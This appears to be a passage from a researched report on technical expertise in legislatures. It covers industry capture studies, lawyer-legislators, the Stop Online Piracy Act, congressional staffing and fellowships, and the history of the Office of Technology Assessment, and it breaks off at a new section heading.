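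The seven-point gap is statistically significant, but it fell to about three points after Hansen and colleagues controlled for the main sponsor's party, other personal characteristics and district. Given its standard error, that smaller estimate is compatible with anything from about three points less pro-industry to eight points more. Party had a clearer effect. Republican sponsors were roughly nine points more likely to introduce a pro-industry bill.

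Classification errors may hide part of the true difference. The program classified only 73% of its test bills correctly, and two human readers agreed on 70% of the bills they both coded. If the program mislabelled a quarter of the bills in each group at random, a true gap of 14 points would appear as seven. The gap was nine points among the bills coded by hand, but there were so few of them that it could easily be due to chance.

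### Bills that never appear

An industry may care more about stopping bills than about passing them. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared how many insurance bills and amendments each legislature considered in 2007, 2009 and 2011. The average was 516. In their simplest model, a legislature with 5% of its members from insurance considered about 270 fewer than one with none.

This estimate is much less certain than it looks. Adjusting for the year and the total number of bills reduced it to 118, which was no longer statistically significant. Also adjusting for party control, lobbying groups, insurance employment and how professional the legislature was raised it to 472. A different statistical model with the same adjustments gives only about 80, which is also not statistically significant.

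It is also hard to believe that the insurance professionals alone caused the larger estimated effects. The average state legislature has about 150 members, so 5% is seven or eight people. To account for 472 missing bills and amendments, each of them would have had to prevent about 60. This is possible, since stopping one major bill also stops its amendments, but it seems more likely that states with many insurance professionals in office differ in other ways. For instance, their voters may want less regulation, and so elect more business people and fewer legislators who want to regulate business.

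The results for individual bills are correlations too. Insurance professionals may sponsor bills friendlier to insurers because of their careers, or people who already think well of insurers may be more likely to work for them. In a summary for general readers, Hansen stresses that the differences were small. He still suggests, in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, recruiting candidates from a wider range of occupations, because overrepresented professions can bias policy towards the industries they come from. Electing more engineers would widen that range, but technology executives might just give another industry its own members in office.

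### Lawyers who never practised

Studying lawyers makes it easier to separate the effects of training from those of a career, because some legislators have a law degree but never practised. Matter and Stutzer (2015), in *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law*, studied votes on tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by others. Many bills would limit these lawsuits, for instance by capping the damages victims can receive. The tort system involved about $265 billion in 2010, and lawyers' fees took perhaps 30% or more of that, so lawyers have a clear interest in preserving it.

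The analysis covers 64 roll-call votes in Congress and 17 state legislatures between 1995 and 2014. The table shows percentage-point differences in the probability of voting yes, after allowing for other characteristics of the legislators.

| Votes | Practising or former lawyers compared with other members | Republicans compared with Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 14 votes to restrict lawsuits | −7.3 | +84.6 |
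| States, 38 votes to restrict lawsuits | −6.9 | +83.7 |
| States, 12 votes to make suing easier | +7.9 | −82.6 |

Party mattered far more than profession, but the lawyers voted in a consistent pattern. They were less willing than other legislators to restrict lawsuits and more willing to extend them, so a general dislike of change can't explain their votes. The difference also appeared within both parties in Congress. Matter and Stutzer never found a gap nearly as large between lawyers and other members in 200 random samples of votes on other subjects.

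Matter and Stutzer think it unlikely that lawyers vote this way because they understand tort law better. Legal scholars disagree about which tort system is best, they argue, so knowing more shouldn't push lawyers in one direction. In Congress, members with a law degree who had neither practised nor joined a bar association were only 2.5 points less likely than non-lawyers to support restrictions, a difference that could easily be chance. If legal training were responsible, they should have voted more like practising lawyers.

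But that comparison covers only 29 people, and its average combines opposite results for the two parties. The Democrats among them were nine points less likely than other Democrats to support restrictions, a statistically significant difference, while the Republicans were about four points more likely than other Republicans to do so. With so few people in each party, a handful of unusual members could produce either result. The evidence points slightly more towards career than training.

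Other comparisons suggest that lawyers' interests matter. Members who had recently practised were 7.7 points more likely than non-lawyers to support extending tort law, compared with 4.4 points for other lawyers. In the four states with lifetime term limits, lawyers who couldn't run again were 6.8 points more likely to support extensions, while the 4.1-point difference for those who could run again was not statistically significant. Matter and Stutzer interpret this as members pursuing private interests more freely when they no longer face re-election.

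These results don't clearly separate financial motives from a shared outlook. A legislator who recently practiced law is more likely to return to practice, but her professional opinions are also fresher. A lawyer in her last term may be thinking about future fees, or may finally be voting as she thinks right. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because requiring members to sell their shares or wait before taking a job could reduce the influence of money but would do little to change what a former lawyer thinks of lawsuits.

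A modest bias can still change the law when votes are close. Matter and Stutzer recounted the votes on these bills without the lawyers' votes. Every bill that passed in Congress would still have passed, but five of the 50 state votes would have gone the other way.

The lawyers' votes also complicate Dickinson's proposal for avoiding capture. Dickinson argues that legislatures should rarely write special laws for new technologies, partly because large technology companies will help shape them, and that courts can handle most problems with general law, including tort law. But tort law has a powerful industry of its own, and around a third of House members come from it.

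### Bills that arrive already written

A company that wants to influence a bill can draft it, which saves a busy legislator a lot of work. This is unusually easy to see in California, where official bill analyses often name the sponsor, the outside organisation that asked for the legislation. The political scientist Mary Kroeger has used the state's records to study bills written by outside groups. These groups can be companies, trade unions, charities or professional associations, so outside authorship alone is not a sign of capture.

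In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez examined when state legislators use ready-made bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes pro-business laws. Lawmakers relied on these bills more when they lacked the time, staff or expertise to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business.

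Relying on industry drafts and sharing the industry's outlook seem to reinforce each other. A legislator with no time to write a bill still chooses whose draft to use, and will naturally choose one from people she trusts. A former engineer could spot a bad definition in a software company's draft, but only if she has time to read it, and she has no more time than her colleagues. She also has no special knowledge of the many other subjects she votes on, so technical training can make up for only a small part of a legislature's staff shortage.

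Researchers could use records like California's to test this by checking whether members with computing backgrounds introduce fewer industry-written bills on computing than their colleagues do, and whether they change the drafts more before a vote. If knowledge reduces dependence on industry, these members should differ from their colleagues in both ways on computing bills but not on farming bills. If a shared outlook matters more, former employees of technology companies should introduce more of the industry's drafts and change them less.

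### How AI companies persuade

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American policy for general-purpose AI. The experts worried most about capture leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels most often:

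| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The counts show which channels experts thought of in 2024, not how much each one changed policy. Agenda-setting came first. This fits the insurance research, in which the choice of bills to consider may have mattered more than the slant of those bills. Academic capture, in which companies gain influence over university research, is a particular problem for legislators who want independent advice. A member who distrusts a company's figures would turn to a professor, but the company may have funded the professor's work. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and policy, more technical expertise in government and civil society, and stricter transparency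 and ethics rules.

Two years later, Tran and colleagues tested part of the worry about information: whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They studied 2,664 substantial comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules or requests for information. Comments of the same length from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

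Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They did find that 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own material, but these 38 included campaign groups and universities as well as companies.

This is reassuring about one channel, but a count of citations leaves out the information that makes officials most dependent on companies. A developer that has tested its own unreleased model can describe the results without citing anything, and nobody outside the company can check them. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to the associations that represent them. A company may also make its case to a legislator in a private meeting, whereas its comments to agencies are public.

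### The Stop Online Piracy Act

The fight over the Stop Online Piracy Act shows how hard it can be to separate expertise from an industry's interest. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the bill in October 2011 to target foreign websites offering pirated films and music. It would have let courts order internet providers to block access to these sites, search engines to remove links to them, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with them. Film studios and record companies supported the bill, while Google, Facebook and other internet companies opposed it.

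Many prominent internet engineers also objected. The bill would have made providers interfere with the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find sites. Engineers were then introducing a security system that lets a computer check whether the translation is genuine. A blocked or redirected answer could look the same as an attack under that system. Users could also avoid the block by using a foreign server, so the measure might weaken security without stopping much piracy.

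Internet companies had their own reasons to oppose the bill, since it could have brought them legal costs and the burden of policing links. A legislator who voted their way might have understood the engineering, shared the companies' outlook or wanted their support. All three explanations fit Jared Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet businesses and who opposed the bill in the House Judiciary Committee. Zoe Lofgren, a lawyer without a technical background who represented part of Silicon Valley, also opposed it there. Her opposition shows that a member could take up the engineers' case without their training, although she also had constituents who worked for the companies.

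The best evidence that the technical objection was sound came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre with less to gain than the industry. It reviewed the proposal at Lofgren's request and warned that the blocking would probably be ineffective and could harm internet security. The review can't show why any particular member opposed the bill, but it does show that a member could have had good technical reasons to oppose it.

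In January 2012 the bill's main sponsor, Lamar Smith, said he would remove the domain-blocking provision, which answered the engineers' main complaint but left much of what the companies disliked. This change could have helped reveal members' motives, because those who cared only about security should have become more willing to support the bill, while those defending the companies should have kept opposing it. But a few days later Wikipedia and many other websites shut down for a day in protest, the public flooded Congress with calls, and the bill's leaders shelved it without a final vote. Even a vote would have left some doubt about motives, because many opponents also objected that the bill would restrict free speech, and removing the blocking provision did not fully answer that objection.

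### Evidence that could tell them apart

The influence of technical knowledge is easiest to distinguish from that of industry loyalty when the two would lead a legislator to vote differently. Suppose a company asks a legislature to require age checks on websites, using a product that it sells and that doesn't work. A member who understands the product and is independent of the company should oppose the requirement, while a captured member would support it. The reverse case is a rule that companies say they can't follow but outside specialists think they could. If former technology workers reject the first proposal and support the second, their knowledge probably influences their votes more than their loyalty to the industry does.

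Researchers could also compare legislators who used to work for rival companies in the same industry. Large cloud companies and small software firms employ people with much the same training, but a costly licensing rule may protect the large companies from new competitors. If legislators from both kinds of company agree on whether the rule is workable, shared knowledge is a plausible reason, but it is a poor explanation if each group supports whatever helps its former employers.

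An experiment could separate the routes more directly. Researchers would find a claim that an industry was making about a real bill, commission an independent analysis that contradicted it, and send the analysis to randomly chosen legislators. They would then ask all the legislators privately whether they believed the claim, and later record how they voted:

- If members had depended on the industry's information, those without technical training who received the analysis should change their minds most, because trained members would already have doubted the claim.
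- If a shared outlook was responsible, former industry employees should be the least persuaded, including those with the training to follow the analysis.
- If material reward was responsible, members might accept privately that the claim was false and still vote with the industry.

Party pressure could also produce that last result, so researchers would have to compare members of the same party who had different financial ties to the industry. The current Congress has only five software company executives, too few for this comparison. State legislatures have many more members, but even there researchers would probably need to combine several states and several bills.

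## Technical staff and fellows in legislatures

Legislators who cannot tell whether a company's claim is true can ask staff with technical training. If this works well enough, a legislature needs technically trained staff more than technically trained members. It works only if the legislature employs such staff, members listen to them, and the staff do not themselves depend on the industry.

### What staff do to a bill

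Members of the US Congress have personal staff, including legislative assistants who each cover several subjects. These assistants explain what a bill would do, recommend whether to co-sponsor it, meet lobbyists and constituents, and turn the member's ideas into instructions for the drafting lawyers. Committee staff work for either the majority or the minority on a committee and usually know one subject much better than a legislative assistant does. They suggest witnesses, write questions for hearings, review the text before the committee votes, and negotiate changes with the other party and the other chamber. Kirshenbaum (2024), who studied senior congressional staff working on science policy for her doctoral research, describes them as critical influencers who connect members with knowledge.

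Before a legislator reads a draft, her staff have already decided which experts to call and which objections to mention. A technically trained assistant can therefore matter most before the legislator knows there is a question to ask.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, gives two examples of technical problems in legislation. In 2009 Congress put $30 billion into digitising medical records without settling how hospitals would transfer them to each other. In 2016 legislators drafted a bill that would have effectively banned end-to-end encryption. An assistant who had worked on hospital software could have spotted the first problem in an early draft, and one who had worked on cryptography could have spotted the second. Someone may have done so, however, since members sometimes go ahead despite a warning.

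### How many there are, and what they earn

Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted House staff from the chamber's telephone directories, because no House source tracks the number authoritatively. The directories may miss some people and include others who have left, but the trend is clear:

| Year | Staff in members' offices | Committee staff |
|---|---|---|
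| 1977 | 6,556 | 1,891 |
| 1992 | 6,932 | 2,233 |
| 1995 | 6,502 | 1,258 |
| 2019 | 6,675 | 1,229 |
| 2023 | 6,680 | 1,170 |

Committees lost more than a third of their staff between 1994 and 1995 and never regained them. The House Science Committee's staff shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016, according to the Brennan Center. People in these posts could specialise in one technology.

The average member's office had 15 staff in 2023, but only about eight worked in Washington, including a chief of staff, a scheduler and press staff. If four of those eight handle legislation and divide 24 subjects equally, each covers six, so a computer scientist in that job would spend most of her week on subjects other than computing.

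The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025) puts median pay, in 2025 dollars, at $78,605 for a legislative assistant, $120,715 for a legislative director, $120,873 for a professional staff member on a committee, and $147,428 for a committee counsel. An experienced software engineer can usually earn far more outside Congress than a legislative assistant's salary, but the gap is smaller for a committee counsel's salary.

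The average congressional staffer stays in a job for about three years, according to a New America report cited by Quorum, which sells software to lobbyists, though many then move to another job in Congress. The Congressional Research Service warns against generalising about tenure, because every House office is a separate employer and a member's defeat can end every job in that office at once.

Good figures on technical training are scarce. The Brennan Center reports that 2% of congressional staff have a PhD. If the House matches that average, it employs about 185 people with doctorates. That count includes historians and economists but leaves out programmers with a bachelor's degree.

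### A legislature with much less

Many state legislators have far less help. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an unnamed southern legislature with part-time members, short annual sessions and little staff support. It had a joint committee on veterans' affairs, which held hearings and worked with the state's veterans department, but abolished it in a wider reorganisation aimed at other, costly committees.

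After the change, the share of bills about veterans that the median House member co-sponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. In the state Senate it fell from 15.9% to 10.5%. Co-sponsorship of bills on other subjects showed no similar drop. Zelizer attributes the decline to members losing their source of information. That is plausible, but a committee also publicizes its subject and gives members someone to please, so the loss of information may account for only part of the decline.

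California's full-time legislature still depends on lobbyists despite its greater resources. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, an interview study about health policy, one participant wished that "our bill ideas were driven by evidence instead of lobbyists". Participants thought closer ties to universities, including fellowships and joint workshops, would help.

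### What has changed since 2019

*Building a 21st Century Congress* (2019), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the fullest account of the problem in Washington. It draws on the views of more than 140 people, including former members, staff, scientists, lobbyists and policy experts. The Belfer Center concluded that Congress was one of the most heavily advised bodies in the world but could not absorb the advice. Some of it was biased, too dense to use quickly, or without clear implications for policy, and offices had too few experienced people to sort through it. The Belfer Center recommended more permanent technical staff, more fellows, larger budgets and a new support agency for science and technology.

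In a 2020 follow-up, the Belfer Center reported that none of its interviewees thought Congress had enough expertise in science and technology. Many of the interviewees work in the field and would benefit from reforms that add expertise. Their agreement is decent evidence that staff feel overwhelmed, but weak evidence of how much better the laws would be with more experts.

Pay has improved since then, especially for the lowest-paid aides. After the House set a minimum salary of $45,000, the share of congressional aides earning less than a living wage fell from 13% in 2020 to 4.6% in 2023, according to figures from the non-profit Issue One in Roll Call (2026). The House has also separated staff pay from members' pay and created a digital services team, and Congress has expanded a science unit in one of its support agencies.

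The number of people available to read the advice has not grown. Members' 441 offices had five more staff in total in 2023 than in 2019, and committees had 59 fewer. High turnover and lost expertise were still problems in March 2026, according to *Testimony of Omar Awan* (Awan, 2026). Awan, a former director of strategy in the House administration, told a House subcommittee that offices still set pay individually, without a reliable benchmark for a sustainable team. He now runs an organisation that analyses staff pay, so he has a stake in the subject, but he also led the analysis behind the first meaningful rise in the House's staff pay budget in over a decade.

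### Choosing whom to believe

A legislator who relies on advisers for technical knowledge still has to choose them well. Suppose she has two applicants who sound equally confident, but one would answer 90% of her technical questions correctly and the other 60%. If she can't tell which is better, she will hire the better one half the time and get the right answer to 75% of her questions on average. If her own training lets her pick the better applicant 80% of the time, the average rises to 84%. But if someone else has vetted the applicants so that both are right 90% of the time, she gets 90% without any training of her own.

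On these figures, good vetting of advisers is worth more than a trained member. Vetting can establish an adviser's competence fairly well, but it is less useful for finding out what the adviser wants. A cryptographer can be right about every technical question and still mention only the risks she cares about. A member with the same training would be more likely to notice what was missing.

Democratic and Republican congressional committees cite largely different scientific papers, according to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises a study in *Science* of policy documents from 1995 to 2021. A member who relies on her own party's committee staff may therefore get accurate summaries of only part of the evidence. She also has to decide for herself whether a technical flaw matters enough to justify what she would lose politically by fixing it, because no adviser can settle that for her.

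### Briefings on randomly chosen bills

Zelizer worked as an intern for the southern legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus to test whether briefings change what legislators do. The experiment covered 76 House members and 16 bills about veterans, or 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four bills at random and gave a briefing on them, almost always in person. A one-page handout set out the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost. Because the briefings were assigned at random, any systematic difference between the briefed and unbriefed pairs should be due to the briefings.

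Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the bills Zelizer had not. After allowing for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points (standard error 1.7). The briefings don't seem to have worked simply by reminding legislators that a bill existed, because the effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which everyone would have known about. In a second experiment the following year, Zelizer found that sharing an office with a briefed colleague had nearly 80% of the effect of a direct briefing.

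These results allow a rough comparison between being briefed on a subject and having personal experience of it. In the session before the experiment, House members who had served in the military co-sponsored 10.4% of veterans' bills, compared with 5.4% for other members. That gap of 5.0 percentage points is the same size as the effect of a briefing. The match is partly luck, and former soldiers may support veterans' bills out of sympathy rather than knowledge. Still, the match suggests that a competent briefing may largely replace personal experience when legislators decide whether to support an existing bill.

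Staff expertise probably can't do the same for agenda-setting, because a staffer can brief a member only on a bill that someone has already thought of writing. Members' own experience seems to influence which bills they sponsor. Former soldiers, for example, held 25 of the 99 House seats but sponsored 30 of the 43 veterans' bills introduced there.

Briefings mainly persuaded legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. They had little or no effect on those who didn't, so they widened the gap between the two groups. In a separate experiment, bills gained support when a bipartisan caucus of new members discussed them as a group, and support rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. These results suggest that who takes part in a discussion may matter as much as the information provided.

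### The bill with a mistake in it

Most of the briefings described sound bills, so more co-sponsorship doesn't show better judgement. But one bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings pointed out. Among legislators who were not told about the error, 78% co-sponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Among those who were briefed, the co-sponsorship rate was 16 points lower and the share voting for the bill was 17 points lower.

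This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring bill quality, but the evidence is weak. It concerns a single bill, which Zelizer singled out afterwards, and neither difference is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The sponsor also corrected the error after the briefings, then asked for co-sponsors during the floor debate, so the briefed legislators seem to have held back from a bill that no longer had the flaw. If so, they knew about the flaw but could not tell that it had been fixed. Legislators who rely on briefings need a new one whenever the text changes, unless they understand the problem well enough to check the text themselves.

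### Who delivers the information

A year later, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran a variation of the experiment in the same chamber, reported in *The Limits of Lobbying*. A legislative staffer briefed some members, and a citizen advocate gave the same information to others. The advocate was a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature. The table shows the effects on co-sponsorship after allowing for differences between bills.

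| Year | Who gave the briefing | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Staffer | +5.0 | 1.7 |
| 2016 | Staffer | +4.0 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | Advocate | −1.2 | 2.1 |

Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer. The raw co-sponsorship rate was 26.7% after a staffer's briefing and 16.3% without one, but by chance the staffer had covered more of the popular bills. Neither the adjusted effect of 4.0 percentage points nor the gap of about five points between the staffer and the advocate is statistically significant on its own.

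Still, the second result for the staffer is close to the first. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 4.8 points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 8. It is therefore fairly likely that staff briefings change co-sponsorship in this legislature, but the evidence that legislators trust staff more than advocates is only suggestive.

Three further experiments, in a northern state with a full-time legislature, found that emailed research from college lobbyists did not make legislators more likely to tweet support for student aid or college grants. Between 0% and 3.4% of legislators in each group tweeted, too few for these tests to detect most realistic effects.

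None of the bills concerned technology. Legislators already knew roughly what veterans need, and hardly anyone in politics opposes helping them. A briefing on encryption would start from much less shared knowledge and face well-funded opponents, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

### Putting researchers in touch with Congress

Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of its kind in the US Congress. It began in 2019 and covered 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, all concerned with child and family policy. In the offices assigned to the programme, a policy associate first asked staff what they needed to know. The programme then matched each office with a small team of researchers, trained the researchers to work with legislators, and arranged meetings. The other offices received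 publicly available research materials.

Over the next six months, 23% more of the programme's offices than of the other offices introduced a bill that referred to research evidence. Crowley and colleagues don't say whether they mean percentage points, but they probably do. Their percentages imply that they analysed 92 offices and that 60 of these introduced such a bill. If the two groups were equal in size, a gap of 23 points means about 77% of the programme's offices and 54% of the others. A relative increase of 23% would be a gap of only 14 points, which is too small to be significant with so few offices, and Crowley and Scott call the result significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*. Even if the measured gap was 23 points, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 42 points.

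The programme did not make offices more likely to introduce a bill about children and families. Staff in the programme valued research 7% more as a way of understanding issues, but they did not value it more for direct use in designing policy or for defending a position they already held. Crowley and colleagues don't report whether any of the bills became law.

The trial measured the wording of bills and counted any bill that cited a study or merely called for one, so an office could meet the standard by adding a sentence that orders a report. Crowley and Scott note that federal behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that didn't. But sponsors with experienced staff and good prospects probably take more care over their bills, so adding citations to a weak bill may not help it pass. The programme's developers also evaluated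 it, which is common in early trials, but the result needs to be replicated independently.

Later work has the same limitation. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) report sending state legislators up to 75 emails summarizing research during the pandemic. Recipients published 24% more social media posts using research language about COVID-19 than a control group did. They may have understood more, or only picked up the vocabulary.

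### Fellowships

Fellowships supply expertise more directly, by placing a scientist in a legislator's office for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed people with doctorates in Congress and federal agencies since 1973. TechCongress places technologists in Congress for a year. The newer Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who work on AI, biosecurity and other emerging technologies. The programmes select the fellows, usually pay them, and let fellows and offices choose each other, so an office gets a vetted adviser at little or no cost.

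Belfer's interviewees praised fellows as translators and "reality checkers". They said that besides technical skill, fellows need to be able to explain things to people who aren't scientists and accept that an office may decide against the evidence for other reasons. Most interviewees thought that experienced specialists would be more useful than recent graduates, partly because colleagues would find them more credible. The Belfer Center doubts that technical staff could persuade members to defy their party's leaders.

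Nearly all the evidence that fellowships work comes from former fellows, the offices that chose them and the programmes themselves. No independent study appears to have tested whether fellows change legislation. Crowley and Scott note that fellowships reach only a handful of scientists a year, but they were arguing for their own alternative. Comparing offices with and without fellows would not show whether fellows make a difference, because an office that asks for a technologist is already interested in technology. If several offices want the same fellow and she is happy with any of them, the programme could choose her office by lot and then compare the bills those offices write.

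### Who pays the fellows

In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was paying AI fellows in influential congressional offices with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on speculative catastrophes rather than present harms such as discrimination, and steer it towards licensing rules that would protect the leading companies. Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows through AAAS. The programmes replied that donors do not choose the fellows or direct their work.

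That reply covers only instructions from donors, who can also influence Congress without giving any. A donor that funds fellowships in AI rather than, say, labour law affects which subjects Congress has experts on. If a programme attracts people who share the donor's concerns, their advice may lean the same way even when it is sincere.

The criticism does not show that fellows make the law worse. An office that loses its fellow may turn instead to a company's lobbyist, who has at least as strong an interest in the outcome. Funding fellows through many donors, or through Congress itself, would weaken the objection and keep their expertise. Until that happens, members should at least know who pays their fellows.

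### The next job

Permanent staff have a different kind of interest, because many later become lobbyists. A Republican congressman on the House Science Committee told the Brennan Center that lobbyists tend to have worked in Congress and so understand what information members can use.

The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The departure did not change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so clients must have been paying largely for access. In a 2014 study, Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that when politicians move from one subject to another, lobbyists who know them tend to follow, and that connections earn a larger premium than expertise.

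Staff may start preparing for a lobbying career before they leave. The political scientists Michael Shepherd and Hye Young You found in 2020 that members who employed future lobbyists got more legislation through, especially in those staffers' last term. These members also sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the subjects lobbying clients care about most, and gave lobbying firms more access. These are correlations, and ambitious staff may seek out busy offices, but they suggest that a future lobbyist can make a member look more effective while shifting the member's agenda towards future clients.

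No study seems to have tested whether technical staff are more exposed to this temptation. If lobbying firms pay mainly for connections, a cryptographer's technical knowledge adds less to what they would pay her than her years with a powerful senator. She can also go back to engineering, but the jobs may be at companies her office is trying to regulate. Fellows face this choice soonest because a one-year post means looking for the next job almost at once, and the Belfer Center found that programmes often struggle to match them with permanent work. A permanent technical post at a committee counsel's salary would give some of them a reason to stay.

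## Advisory bodies that serve parliaments

Some parliaments employ specialists in a permanent office that serves every party, so their jobs don't depend on one member's re-election or one donor's money. The best known was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked for the US Congress from 1974 to 1995. If such an office works well, a parliament might get sound technical advice even with very few technically trained members.

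### From a committee's question to a law

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, carried out for lawmakers. The 1972 Act that created the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) asked for early warning of a technology's good and bad effects but set no method for finding them. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, scholars never agreed on a method either, and in practice the term came to mean whatever OTA was doing at the time.

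In 1983, a congressional committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine the polygraph, or lie detector. A committee's chair normally made such requests, which needed the agreement of the committee's senior minority member and then the approval of OTA's board. OTA's staff reviewed existing research and ran no tests of their own. They concluded that polygraphs detected lies better than chance in criminal investigations, though with considerable error, and that the science did not support using them to screen employees for security.

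A lie detection test can be useful for questioning suspects but nearly worthless for screening staff. Suppose it catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 20% of honest people. If the police test 100 suspects and half are lying, it flags 40 liars and 10 honest people, so 80% of those flagged are lying. If an employer tests 1,000 staff and only ten are lying, it flags eight liars and 198 honest people, so only 4% of those flagged are lying.

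In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which The New Atlantis attributes in large part to OTA's findings. The Act bans most polygraph screening by private employers but lets them test workers they reasonably suspect of a particular theft, which fits the evidence fairly well. Polygraphs work no better on government employees, so Congress must have had reasons other than the evidence for exempting government employers.

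### How OTA became neutral

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly because it didn't trust the president's experts. In 1972 Charles Mosher, a Republican congressman, complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by experts in the executive agencies. OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers.

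Despite this balance, board members at first placed their own aides at OTA, and critics accused Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, of running it for his own purposes. Russell Peterson, the second director, took control of hiring. John Gibbons, who succeeded him in 1979, kept OTA out of controversy by having its reports set out several options without recommending one.

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* attributes the neutrality of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to the structure of Congress rather than to the experts' character. OTA answered to two parties and two chambers, so advice that pleased one side could lose it the support of another. A president's advisers answer to one person and have more reason to take his side. OTA's history fits this explanation only roughly, because its board was just as balanced in the years when board members were handing out jobs.

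Many Republicans never accepted that OTA was neutral. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. Carter concluded that the prospect of a working shield was too remote to base policy on. The paper lacked OTA's usual advisory panel, but two fuller OTA reports were also pessimistic. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the reports were largely technical and not partisan. A legislator who couldn't follow the physics had no way to tell whether an unwelcome report was biased or correct.

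By the time it closed, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had produced about 750 publications. In its mature years it completed 20 to 30 reports a year, at around half a million dollars each. Its staff of 140 to 200 consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts each year.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $20 million a year, only 1% of that spending, but closing it let them say they had abolished an agency. They also argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work and was too slow, since most reports took 18 to 24 months. Some also resented its work on missile defence.

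Few members of Congress had a personal reason to defend OTA, which worked mainly for committee chairs. Blair recalls that about a third of the new Congress had just arrived and didn't know what OTA was. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that neutrality, the strategy Bimber thinks suited Congress, had left OTA with few enemies but no constituency.

Even so, OTA nearly survived. The House voted to move its functions to the Congressional Research Service, but a Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the Service. Ripin and Fainberg write that opponents killed OTA only narrowly after it had survived the House, and they name several Republicans who supported it, including Senators Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley. Because the margin was so small, any of these causes could have decided the outcome.

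### Whether Congress missed it

OTA's supporters point to expensive mistakes Congress has made since the office closed. According to the Brennan Center, Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011 on a "virtual" border fence of sensors and cameras that didn't work properly, apparently relying on assurances from its builder, Boeing. A 1994 OTA study of the Social Security Administration's plans for new computers helped Congress save several hundred million dollars, more than OTA cost in ten years. But another congressional agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had already raised problems with those plans. The GAO still existed when Congress started spending on the fence in 2005, and nobody can know whether a committee would have asked OTA about it.

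Ban, Park and You provide better evidence in *How Are Politicians Informed?* They collected records of 755,540 witnesses at congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, and compared the two House committees that had relied most on OTA with the other committees, before and after it closed. The share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24% in the two committees relative to the others, which suggests that they did not replace OTA with outside experts. The average share before the closure was 7.3%, so this is a fall of nearly two percentage points.

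Ban and colleagues suggest that OTA's staff had helped committees find experts and judge between them. If so, in-house specialists make outside advice easier to use, and a committee that loses them will get less outside advice too. But the affected group has only two committees, so any other change in them in 1995 could have produced the same result. Deep cuts in committee staff came that same year and may have hurt these two committees more because their subjects were more technical.

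### What Congress has now

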